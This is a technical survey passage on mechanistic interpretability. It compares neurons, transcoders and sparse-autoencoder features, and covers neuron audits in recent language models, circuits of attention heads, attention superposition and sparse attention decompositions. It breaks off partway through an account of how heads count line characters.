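The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) doesn't directly settle whether neurons or learned features are better, although its main finding appears to. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested how well different methods find the part of a vector that holds a known variable, such as the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. To check a candidate, they copied that part of the vector from a run on another question into the run on the original question. If the correct option was third in the other question, the model should then choose the third option in the original.

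For this variable in Gemma 2 2B, on easy science questions, directions trained with supervision gave the expected answer in 76% of trials, averaged across layers. The average was 63% for plain coordinates, 54% for sparse-autoencoder features, and 43% for the whole vector. Across the benchmark, supervised directions were generally best, and sparse-autoencoder features were no better than plain coordinates.

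But Mueller and colleagues also call any coordinate of a hidden vector a "neuron", and most of the vectors in this benchmark came from the residual stream. The benchmark therefore gives little evidence about neurons inside an MLP. It gives stronger evidence against learned features, which did no better than these coordinates even though the architecture gives no reason to expect the coordinates to align with features. No method, including supervised directions, clearly found the carried 1 in two-digit addition.

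The benchmark's other part compares ways of finding circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks. Arora and colleagues describe RelP as the best method there, but in their results for Llama 3.1 its average error was 0.08, the same as ordinary attribution patching. RelP's advantage may be greater for single neurons than for whole heads and blocks.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared neurons with transcoders more directly in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. A transcoder is a second model that learns to predict an MLP block's output from its input, using only a few active features at a time. Instead of training a second model, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the MLP's most active neurons at each token, usually around 50, and treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. This worked badly until they trained a single linear correction to the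 output. Gemma 3 4B's predictions then stayed closer to the original model's than they did with transcoders. The transcoders still reproduced the MLP outputs more accurately, which suggests that some of what they capture has little effect on the model's predictions.

Many transcoder features were also close copies of neurons. In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these copies made up 58% of feature activations in the smallest model and 83% in the largest. Usually, when the researchers retrained a transcoder from different random weights, more than half of the features that reappeared were copies of neurons. This partly explains the instability that Paulo and Belrose found in sparse autoencoders, because features that match something in the network's own basis are more likely to return.

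Other results were less favourable to neurons. Early layers had few such copies. For 75.6% of 1,500 common two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature's strongest example contained the phrase, while the figure for neurons was close to zero. At their strongest activations, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but they were harder to interpret across their whole activation range.

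In one example, translating the Russian word for "red" activated three polysemantic neurons in Gemma 3 4B. The transcoder had features specific to red, each combining two to four neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as preliminary evidence that transcoders can separate meanings that neurons mix, but they aren't sure to what extent the original model itself represents such features.

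## Are the neurons of current language models readable?

In three studies published in October and November 2026, researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic argued that the field had given up on single neurons too early. The main evidence against neurons had come from a one-layer model with 512 neurons and from GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019. The new studies examined Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen models with more than 30 billion parameters. All three studies found most neurons readable, though each used a different method to count what a neuron does.

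### The two signs of a gated neuron

These models use gated MLPs of a kind called SwiGLU. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, describe such a neuron by three vectors of weights. Two of them read from the residual stream x and set the neuron's activation a. The third determines what the neuron adds to the stream:

a = SiLU(w_gate · x) × (w_in · x)

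addition to the stream = a × w_out

The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero, so the first factor works as a gate. If w_gate · x is 3, the gate is open, with a value of about 2.9. The activation is then about 5.7 when w_in · x is 2, and about −5.7 when w_in · x is −2. If w_gate · x is −3, the gate is nearly closed, at about −0.14, and the same two values of w_in · x give activations of only about −0.3 and 0.3.

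A ReLU neuron is either off or positive, but a SwiGLU neuron can be strongly active with either sign, and a negative activation adds the opposite vector to the residual stream. Cammarata calls the two signs the neuron's poles and counts the jobs of each separately, which affects the figures. The neuron in Llama's agreement circuit that tracked English plurals with one sign and Spanish and Portuguese verb forms with the other could count as two poles with one job each, though ablating it still removes both jobs.

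### The audit of Qwen3-32B

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Results were roughly similar for mixture-of-experts models, including some with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. By contrast, the project he started at OpenAI in 2023 found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

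The two figures measure different things, so better models and tools don't explain the whole difference. The 2023 project scored how well a written description predicted a neuron's activations. The audit checked whether a pole has one main job, allowing for offshoots.

Whether a neuron seems readable also depends on whether the examiner includes its weaker activations. One neuron responds most strongly to Donald Trump and more weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. A Titanic neuron responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines and other technology of the period. According to Cammarata, including weak activations tends to reveal related roles for a neuron more than it makes the neuron unreadable.

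There are also different ways to set the cut-off. Suppose a neuron's maximum activation is 10, and it exceeds 5 on one token in 100,000. A cut-off at half the maximum keeps only those tokens. A cut-off at the 99th percentile keeps one token in 100, and the neuron responds only weakly to nearly all of them. Cammarata prefers to judge each neuron by its own range rather than by one standard for all neurons.

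The audit's tool also made mistakes because it used only the text before each token. It listed "unrelated jobs" for the Titanic neuron when the neuron was often detecting that "boat" would come next. In small samples that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were free of arbitrary mixtures at strong activations. This is an easier standard than having one main job, since a neuron with four related jobs would pass. He gives the exact score little weight and included one because early reviewers wanted a reference point.

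### Removing the weak activations

Tigges and colleagues described three ways neurons could fail as units. Neurons might rarely play identifiable roles, they might respond strongly to inputs too varied for a short description, or no description might be precise enough to predict their activity. The researchers tested each possibility on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model.

They first checked how many neurons the model needs at each token. In every layer, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts the router had chosen and set the other 92.2% to zero. The loss rose by 2.9%. A loss of 2.00, for example, would become about 2.06, and the model would typically give the correct token about 6% less probability.

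An old objection to judging neurons by their strongest activations is that many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic there, which is why Bricken and colleagues sampled the whole range. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd, so a description that ignores everything in between misses little of what usually matters. But the loss is averaged over tokens, and a weak activation that was crucial on one token in 10,000 would hardly change it.

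### Grouping activations by circuit

Tigges and colleagues sorted a neuron's activations by the computation around them, because two passages can look unrelated and still activate a neuron for the same reason. For each strong activation, they traced which earlier neurons caused it and which later ones it affected. They then grouped activations with similar circuits and called each group a mode. For example, one neuron responds mainly to Colorado but also has a rare mode for tornadoes.

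Most neurons had either a single mode or one that was far more important to the output than the rest. The others had a small number of modes, and the researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Where a neuron has several modes, its connections can show how the network distinguishes them. This partly answers the complaint by Olah and colleagues that a weight between two polysemantic neurons could stand for many different connections. Only some of those connections are in use on a given input.

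A coarse enough grouping would make any unit look simple, so Tigges and colleagues also analysed random directions, the comparison that Szegedy and colleagues introduced for image classifiers. If random directions had as few modes as neurons, the small number would reflect the grouping method more than the neurons. However, the paper's headline figures cover only neurons.

### Predicting activity from a description

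AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a description of each. Tigges and colleagues tested the descriptions in several ways:

- **Detection.** A judge model read the description and decided whether the neuron would be active in a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.
- **Simulation.** The judge predicted the neuron's activity token by token. The researchers ablated the neuron, put the predicted values in its place, and measured how much of the damage this repaired. It recovered 73% of what was recoverable. If a simulation could undo at most 8 of 10 units of damage, for instance, 73% would mean undoing 5.8.
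- **Synthesis.** A model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is the easiest. Huang and colleagues found with GPT-2 XL that a description can do well against random text but get neighbouring cases wrong. A neuron can also score well and still respond to very different things. *DUNE* (2026) gives examples from one layer of Gemma 3 270M, a much smaller model. The neuron with the highest automated interpretability score, 0.93, responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. Another, which scored 0.79, responds to passages about chemistry, biology and software.

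A vague description is less likely to pass the simulation test, because the predicted values have to work in place of the neuron's actual values inside the model. However, the 73% figure applies only where the neuron is strongly active. Synthesis shows that a description contains at least one real trigger, probably the main one, but the description could omit others.

### What a neuron adds

All these tests start from what activates a neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme, looks instead at what the neuron contributes to the output.

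A neuron's activation changes from token to token, but w_out is fixed, so the neuron can only add varying amounts of that vector or its opposite. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore calls a neuron a "context-gated steering vector", meaning a fixed push on the model's output that occurs only in certain contexts.

To read the vector, they used the J-lens, short for Jacobian lens. An older tool, the logit lens, multiplies a vector directly by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens it promotes. This assumes that a middle layer writes a concept along the same direction as the last layer. The J-lens first estimates what the remaining layers do to the vector. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains the calculation:

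1. Choose a position in a text and calculate how a small change in the stream after layer ℓ would alter the final stream, at that position and at later ones. The result is a matrix of slopes, called a Jacobian.
2. Average these matrices over positions and over about a thousand ordinary prompts. This gives a matrix J_ℓ that captures the general effect of a direction rather than its effect in one context.
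3. Multiply the vector by J_ℓ and then by the unembedding matrix W_U, and look at the tokens with the highest scores:

scores = W_U J_ℓ w

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that very noisy slopes at some positions can make the average unreliable, and they have developed a version that filters out much of the noise. A lens that outputs single tokens may also miss a concept that no single word expresses.

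The clearest example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. It is active when a prompt asks about a certain password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and when another asks who wrote the fourth Gospel (traditionally John). When the gate is open, the neuron's activation is always negative, so it adds −w_out, which promotes the token "John". Shone and Dunlap point out that the neuron's automated description, written from the text that activates it, doesn't mention John.

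This neuron seems polysemantic when judged only by the two prompts, but its contribution alone would suggest that it has a single function, promoting "John".

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This directly tests for one drawback of superposition. If a neuron served two unrelated purposes that needed different outputs, its fixed vector would have to contain both, so whenever it was active it would add one that didn't fit the context. The finding suggests that this is rare, though a neuron can still respond to more than one kind of input, as the John neuron does. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

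Avrahamy and colleagues studied the same chat model and reached the less favourable conclusion that most neurons encode several entangled concepts. Their method, ROTATE, finds these concepts without running the model. It rotates one of a neuron's weight vectors until the result strongly affects only a few tokens in the vocabulary, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. It then masks those tokens and searches again, up to 50 times. Each vector it finds, which they call a channel, should represent one of the neuron's concepts.

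To test each channel, a language model wrote text that fitted the channel's description and text that didn't. In layer 18 of Llama, 71% of channels passed, meaning the matching text activated the neuron significantly more than the other text. Chance was 25%, and features from a sparse autoencoder reached at most 49%. Removing one channel from the weights also switched off some of a neuron's activations without changing others.

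These results are compatible with the 1% finding because the studies count different things. Avrahamy and colleagues looked for every concept they could extract from a neuron's weights, including the weights that determine when the neuron is active. Shone and Dunlap counted the concepts it contributes on one occasion. A neuron can be activated by many different inputs and still add nearly the same thing each time.

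### Facts spread over many neurons

Shone and Dunlap also found that they usually had to switch off many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a reader could follow the several routes by which the model recalls it. Turning off the John neuron would therefore probably not remove either fact, though it could weaken both.

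If each neuron contributes to many facts, a model can store more facts than it has neurons without packing unrelated features into them at random. This fits the view in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) that something like superposition probably occurs in the residual stream but not among the neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, that the burden of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit, and that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. Linsefors also cites results from VPD, a Goodfire method that searches a model's weights for working subcomponents and found fewer of them in the MLPs than there are neurons.

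Linsefors limits this claim to well-trained models near their full capacity, and it remains a prediction. It does agree with the privileged-basis argument.

### More neurons in larger models

The 92.2% result comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, extended the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons each model needs per token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9% limit.

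Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
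| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The figure for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model Goodfire studied, also depends on which neurons are counted. Along with its routed experts, the model has a shared expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. When inneratom-ai included the shared expert's neurons, the share of neurons kept under Goodfire's rule rose from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced the share needed to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the router sorted tokens.

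These results show how much there would be to read, but they don't show that any particular neuron is unreadable. At one description per second, it would take a person more than three days to read about the neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs for a single token. Answering a question about one behaviour can require far fewer neurons than preserving the model's predictions over the whole vocabulary, as the 200-neuron agreement circuit shows.

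Both sets of figures come from a limited range of text. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that this matters because interpretability is supposed to reveal unexpected behaviour, including in situations unlike the training data. The post calls for tests on patterns the model has to learn within the prompt, nonsense, system prompts, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), and "glitch" tokens that make models behave strangely. It also proposes that an explanation of the neurons should predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does. The 95% detection rate can't meet that standard because it concerns the neuron's activity, not the model's behaviour.

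### From readable neurons to explained answers

In another Goodfire study, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) measured how often small groups of neurons account for part of a prediction. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts and recorded which neurons most influenced each predicted token. They then linked neurons that appeared together more often than their individual frequencies would suggest, and used an algorithm to divide the resulting graph into "communities" of up to 128 neurons.

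They tested the communities on another ten million prompts. A community passed the test on a prompt if removing the community changed the prediction substantially and removing nearly all the other neurons in the same layers barely changed it. They always kept a few "always on" neurons, which rank among the most important on more than 20% of prompts. They measured the change by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical.

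One community of six neurons in six layers makes the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the normal model predicts "essential", but without the six neurons it predicts "crucial". Removing the community gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only these six and four "always on" neurons, out of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, gave a median divergence of 0.053.

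The neurons in this community are redundant. Removing just one of the six made almost no difference, even when it was the neuron that could do most of the job alone. A researcher who ablated neurons one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered. But in a community that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron ruined the prediction.

Despite such clear cases, communities accounted for at least one layer's contribution on only 10.3% of prompts, against 3% for a random baseline. They accounted for the contributions of twelve or more layers on 3.3%. Of the communities that the researchers classified, 42.3% were for common phrases and 3.7% were for retrieval and computation. Shilov and colleagues stress that the method misses some structure because it considers only the last token of each prompt and puts each neuron in one community at a time. The 10.3% is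 therefore a lower bound on what small groups of neurons can explain, but it is still far from an explanation of ordinary text, even in a model whose neurons may be mostly readable.

Showing that removing readable neurons changes an answer doesn't establish how the model produced it, either. In one of Cammarata's demonstrations, Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Removing 18 neurons related to the film changes the answer to "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons from the same layers has little effect. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, ran similar experiments on smaller models, choosing 12 neurons per question and testing all 4,096 subsets of them.

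When Qwen3-0.6B answered questions about capital cities, setting 12 chosen neurons to zero reduced its preference for the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from a question about a different capital also had almost no effect. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so they seem to have supported answering in general without carrying information about a particular city, which a comparison with random neurons can't detect.

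Two-step questions like the riddle gave better evidence that neurons carry specific content. In three models, copying the activations of 12 neurons from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" usually shifted the answer towards "Simba", and the same held for other films, places and people. Often a few of the neurons were enough to change the answer. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed it, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do so. A label such as "the Lion King neurons" may therefore be accurate without identifying the only set that can produce the answer. Yavuz did not test Goodfire's 18 neurons.

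### What counts as one job

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. The John neuron has two jobs if we count the subjects that activate it, but only one if we count what it adds. A neuron that means one thing when its activation is positive and another when it is negative can be counted as one polysemantic unit or two clean ones. We also need a rule for when related meanings count as the same, as Cammarata acknowledges with the example of similar idioms in two languages. The Gemma neuron for chemistry, biology and software looks like a mixture, but we could also call it a detector of technical writing.

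The best rule depends on the use. For monitoring, what activates a neuron matters, because a monitor that used the John neuron to detect hacking would raise false alarms on Bible passages. What the neuron adds matters more for steering. Shone and Dunlap's results follow the same division. The neurons they selected steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

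Agreeing on a definition would leave other parts of the dispute unresolved. How people label neurons doesn't affect how many are needed per token or what share of predictions small groups can account for. Whether a neuron's meanings are related or arbitrary is also partly a factual question. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90% estimate. To control for people's ability to see connections anywhere, such a study could mix examples from two different neurons and ask raters whether they came from one. If raters found a common theme in the mixed examples as often as in examples from a single neuron, their judgement that a neuron's meanings are related would be weak evidence.

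## Attention heads, from GPT-2 small to larger models

An attention head can do more than a neuron, which only adds varying amounts of one vector to the residual stream. A head in OpenAI's GPT-2 small can write along 64 independent directions, and it also selects the positions it copies from. Its softmax separates it from other heads, for the reasons given in the privileged-basis argument, but a head can still have several functions or share a function with other heads.

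Researchers measure three things about an attention head: which tokens it attends to, what vector it adds to the residual stream, and how the model's predictions change when they alter the head. A head can score high on one measure and low on another. For example, it can attend strongly to a token but copy almost nothing from it, or add a large vector that later layers barely use.

### Induction heads

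Elhage and colleagues (2021) described induction heads, which continue repeated sequences and were early evidence that heads are useful units. If "Harry Potter" has appeared in a text, an induction head raises the score of "Potter" after the next "Harry". Olsson and colleagues (2022) found that models do much worse at such completions without these heads.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, studied an example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 2024 model from Anthropic. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". In its simplest form, induction takes two heads in different layers:

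1. At the first "Sally", a previous-token head attends one position back and adds to the stream the information that the last token was "Aunt".
2. At the second "Aunt", an induction head in a later layer forms a query that matches keys carrying this information. The first "Sally" has such a key, so it gets most of the attention.
3. The induction head copies "Sally" from that position, which raises the score of "Sally" as the next token.

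To see what a real head matches on, Kamath and colleagues took apart its attention score, the number that goes into the softmax. For a query at position i and a key at position j, the score is

s_ij = x_iᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K x_j

where W_Q and W_K are the matrices that produce queries and keys. They wrote each stream vector x as a sum of features from a sparse autoencoder. The score then becomes a sum with one term for each pair of features, one at the query and one at the key, plus terms for biases and for whatever the autoencoder misses.

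In the "Aunt Sally" example, the largest terms showed that the induction heads did something less literal than the three steps above, combining a general preference for names with a specific match for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only in these heads' attention scores, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common aunt names instead. Many heads carry out induction in a model of this size, so the researchers had to do this in about 3–10% of the model's heads. Fewer than half as many were enough when they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, presumably because those heads otherwise compensated.

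Induction heads can also match words that are related but not identical. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examines a head in the same model that works on rhyme. At "gleam", the head attends to the line break that followed "dream" earlier in the poem, because its query and key match on the vowel sound, and then copies it. Other heads match words across languages, or "aunt" with "uncle". These heads copy in the same way as literal induction heads and only match more loosely, so "induction head" is still a fair description of them.

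### The name circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues (2022) traced a longer chain of heads in GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads in 12 layers. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". It can find the name that occurs twice and choose the other one. The researchers measured the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John" and worked backwards from the heads that affected it most. They identified 26 heads and grouped them into seven classes.

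| Class | Heads | Role on this sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and mark the name as repeated |
| Previous-token heads | 2 | At the token after the first "John", record that "John" came before it |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", use that record to detect the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At "to", copy a signal from the second "John" that turns later heads away from that name |
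| Name movers | 3 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Take over much of this work if the name movers are ablated |
| Negative name movers | 2 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and lower its score |

Across many sentences of this kind, the full model scored the correct name 3.56 points higher than the repeated one. With the heads outside the circuit set to their averages, the circuit kept 87% of that gap. Wang and colleagues also removed the same heads from the circuit and the full model to check whether both got worse by the same amount. They usually did, but removing some sets of heads produced clear differences, so the circuit isn't the whole mechanism.

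Surprisingly, ablating all three name movers reduced the gap by only about 5%, because the backup heads began to copy the name. These heads do little copying in the intact model, so their output on a normal run doesn't reveal their backup role.

Later studies revised parts of this account but kept the heads as its components. Wang and colleagues thought that the circuit tracked the positions of the names, but Kissane and colleagues (2024), using sparse autoencoders, found that it tracks whether a name comes before or after "and". *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) identified features that the heads use to communicate and described the circuit's redundant paths in more detail. Researchers had found a correct outline of the circuit by studying heads, but not the content of the signals passing between them.

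### A head with one main job

The negative name movers are puzzling if one looks only at this task, because they push the model towards the wrong answer. McDougall and colleagues (2023) explained one of them, head 7 in layer 10 (10.7), by studying it on ordinary text. They found that it performs what they call copy suppression. If earlier layers favour a token that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that earlier occurrence and lowers the token's score. In "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers might favour repeating "love", and the head would lower the score of "love". Models copy a lot, so copy suppression makes their predictions better calibrated overall, even though it hurts when the copied name is right.

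McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the head's effect comes from copy suppression. They removed everything else the head does and compared the resulting change in the model's predictions with the change from ablating the head's output entirely. Copy suppression accounted for 76.9% of the head's effect, so if the full ablation moved the predictions by 1 unit of KL divergence, the partial one moved them by about 0.23.

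This is much stronger evidence for treating a head as a unit than a role in the name circuit is, because that circuit shows only what a head does on one kind of sentence. The head may still do other things, either within the remaining 23% or too rarely to affect an average over ordinary text.

### One head with several jobs

Head 10.7 seems unusual. Kissane and colleagues surveyed all 144 heads in GPT-2 small and estimated that at least 90% are polysemantic, which leaves at most 14 with a single job. They trained sparse autoencoders on the heads' outputs in each layer, so that each learned feature could be split into one part per head. For each head, they looked at the ten features that depended on it most and judged whether these had anything in common.

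This method may make heads look more polysemantic than they are, because it divides their output into features that each write along one direction. An induction head can copy any word, so it appears as one feature for "you", another for surnames and so on. A person can recognise these as the same job, but that becomes harder when the job is more abstract. Luger and colleagues raise this concern about all methods that divide a head's output into single directions. Still, some heads do several jobs that are hard to see as one. Gould and colleagues (2024) found "successor heads", which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2" but also complete acronyms and copy text.

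Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, divided GPT-2 small's heads without training an autoencoder. They used singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple parts. For the matrix that determines what a head copies, this gives

W_O W_V = Σ_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

Each part reads from the stream along one direction, v_k, and writes along another, u_k, with strength σ_k. The product W_O W_V doesn't depend on the arbitrary choice of coordinates for the head's value vectors. The researchers decomposed the query-key matrices and the MLP matrices in the same way. They then gave every part a weight between 0 and 1 and trained these weights to preserve the model's predictions on a task with as few parts as possible.

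On the name task, a model reduced to about 9% of its parts made the same top prediction as the full model 77% of the time. Its accuracy was 70%, against 79% for the full model. On a pronoun task, about 3% of the parts gave almost the same accuracy as the full model, 75% against 77%. On a task where the answer must be larger than a number given in the text, the reduced model kept 5% of the parts and matched the full model's top prediction only 33% of the time.

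Ahmad and colleagues looked most closely at head 9.6, one of the name movers, and described three of its directions:

- One separates names from actions. "Mary" and "Kevin" have positive values along it, and "went" and "gave" have negative ones.
- Another picks out names and is often stronger at their first mention. In one example, "Kevin" scored 5.22 the first time and 2.07 later.
- The strongest direction has values 20 to 25 times larger at the first token of a text than anywhere else.

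Head 9.6 clearly has internal structure, but this doesn't make it polysemantic. The three directions count as separate functions in that they respond to different things, but they could all serve one job. For example, a head that copies names has to tell names from verbs. The first-token direction might only help the head stay idle, because idle heads tend to attend to that token. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established what each direction causes. Their method also produces perpendicular parts whether or not the head's functions are perpendicular.

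A better example comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how the model breaks lines in text of fixed width and found heads that measure the width of a line. When Luger and colleagues looked at one of these heads on general text, they found three behaviours:

- From a line break, it attends to a previous line break, which is how it helps measure the width.
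- The tokenizer splits "1776" into "1" and "776", and the head attends from the second piece to the first.
- It does the same for long words, for example from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

The researchers found that these three behaviours accounted for most of the examples they looked at. They also compared the head's queries, keys and outputs at the pairs of tokens where it wrote most. In all three, the behaviours formed separate clusters, which suggests that they are distinct inside the head and not just to a human reader. Nobody has yet tried the more direct test of building three heads, each with one of the behaviours, and showing that together they reproduce the original. The description of the second behaviour also needed correction, because the head attends strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, although the tokenizer splits years up to 1999 the same way.

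Ablating this head to study line breaks would therefore also affect how the model handles years and long words. But the head's three behaviours needn't interfere with each other as a neuron's can. A head can write each behaviour along a different direction, so later layers can separate them using that head alone, whereas they need other neurons to tell a neuron's meanings apart. Luger and colleagues therefore distinguish polysemantic heads from heads in superposition. They haven't determined whether superposition is involved in the line-width head.

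### Attention superposition

In attention superposition, several heads jointly implement more attention tasks than there are heads. Suppose, for example, that a model should complete "keep … in" with "mind", "keep … at" with "bay" and "keep … under" with "control". The later word affects how much a head copies from "keep", but not what it copies. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* explains that a single head therefore can't distinguish such phrases. The obvious solution is three heads, one per phrase.

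Two heads are also enough. Whenever head 1 attends to "keep", it adds 1 to the score of "mind", −1 to "bay" and 0.5 to "control". Head 2 adds −1, 1 and 0.5. If the heads attend as follows, the right word always has the highest total:

| Current word | Head 1's attention to "keep" | Head 2's attention to "keep" | "mind" | "bay" | "control" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | 1 | 0 | **1** | −1 | 0.5 |
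| at | 0 | 1 | −1 | **1** | 0.5 |
| under | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | **1** |

At "under", head 1 alone would predict "mind" and head 2 alone would predict "bay", but their sum predicts "control". A researcher who studied the heads separately would label them "mind" and "bay" and miss "keep under control", because neither head ever ranks "control" first. Ablating head 1 would make the model write "keep under bay".

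In a January 2024 research note, Jermyn, Olah and Conerly showed that training can produce arrangements like this. They generated five attention jobs and trained a model to fit them into two heads. The model arranged the jobs much as the toy models of superposition arranged features, as long as each job copied only sparse information. This task was easier than a real head's, because the model received the five correct attention patterns as input and only had to mix them, while a real head has to produce its pattern from queries and keys.

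The evidence from real models is indirect. In *Progress on Attention*, preliminary work from 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for an attention layer in an 18-layer model. Each of the replacement's 100,000 features reads from one position and writes to another, using any mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. A version that limited each feature to one head usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same error, and its features more often connected seemingly unrelated tokens. The researchers took this as moderate evidence for attention superposition.

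It shows that heads share work, but heads can share work and still be readable individually. For example, two heads might both do induction, one better at short distances and the other at long ones. A feature that combined them would be more accurate than one tied to either head, although each head would be readable on its own. As confirmation, Luger and colleagues want a behaviour that is hard to see in any single head and becomes clear only when one looks at several together. In May 2026, they knew of no such example in a real language model.

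### Splitting attention into thousands of smaller heads

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, developed a method for finding the jobs directly. They train a new attention layer, called Lorsa, to reproduce the output of an existing one. It has far more heads, but each reads along a single direction w_v and writes along a single direction w_o. At position i, such a head computes

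z_i = Σ_j A_ij (w_v · x_j)

and would add z_i w_o to the stream. Only the heads with the largest z_i at each token are allowed to contribute. In Llama 3.1 8B, Lorsa replaces the 32 heads of a layer with about 32,000 small ones, of which 128 are active per token.

He et al. found small heads for induction, successors and copy suppression in Pythia-160M. Many were very specific, such as one that does induction only for the word "you". About 25% of the small heads drew on several of the model's original heads. The "you" head, for example, drew almost equally on original heads 5.0 and 5.7.

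In Llama 3.1 8B, small heads work together on arithmetic. For example, given "36+62=", three of them carry information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One is active for numbers from 27 to 43, one for numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one for numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. Another three heads do the same for 62.

The 25% figure measures how the original heads' outputs contribute to units of the size Lorsa uses, and larger units would give a different percentage. Heads 5.0 and 5.7 both do induction in general, so splitting induction into one unit per word will produce many units that draw on both heads. Each head still has a clear description, even though the two share these units.

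Lorsa's units also aren't fully separate. The small heads in Llama share their queries and keys in groups of 128, so a layer has only 256 independent attention patterns. When He and colleagues gave the heads simpler queries and keys of their own, performance dropped. Deciding where to attend may therefore take many dimensions, even when the information copied takes only one. Most of the small heads were inactive. Automatic descriptions of the active ones scored about as well as descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features, with Lorsa better in 6 of 24 comparisons, worse in 3 and no different in 15.

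### Counting characters with several heads

The line-breaking study by Gurnee and colleagues shows in detail how heads can together produce something that none of them produces alone. In one of their prompts, the lines are up to 50 characters long and the current line has reached 42. The next word, "aluminum", would add ten more, counting the space before it and the full stop after it. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly predicts a line break. To do this, it has to count characters, although its input consists only of tokens and doesn't include their lengths.

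The researchers found the count in the residual stream after the first layers. The counts follow a winding curve through six dimensions rather than a straight line, because on a line 150 different counts would have to be either very close together or very far from zero. Replacing the position on this curve with that of a different count changed whether the model predicted a line break. Ablating the six dimensions hurt predictions mainly where a line break came next.

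Five heads in the first layer do most of the initial counting. Each uses the last line break as a marker:

1. For a certain number of tokens after the line break, the head attends only to the line break. It then adds a rough estimate based on that number and an average of about four characters per token. If a head does this for ten tokens, it suggests a count of about 40.
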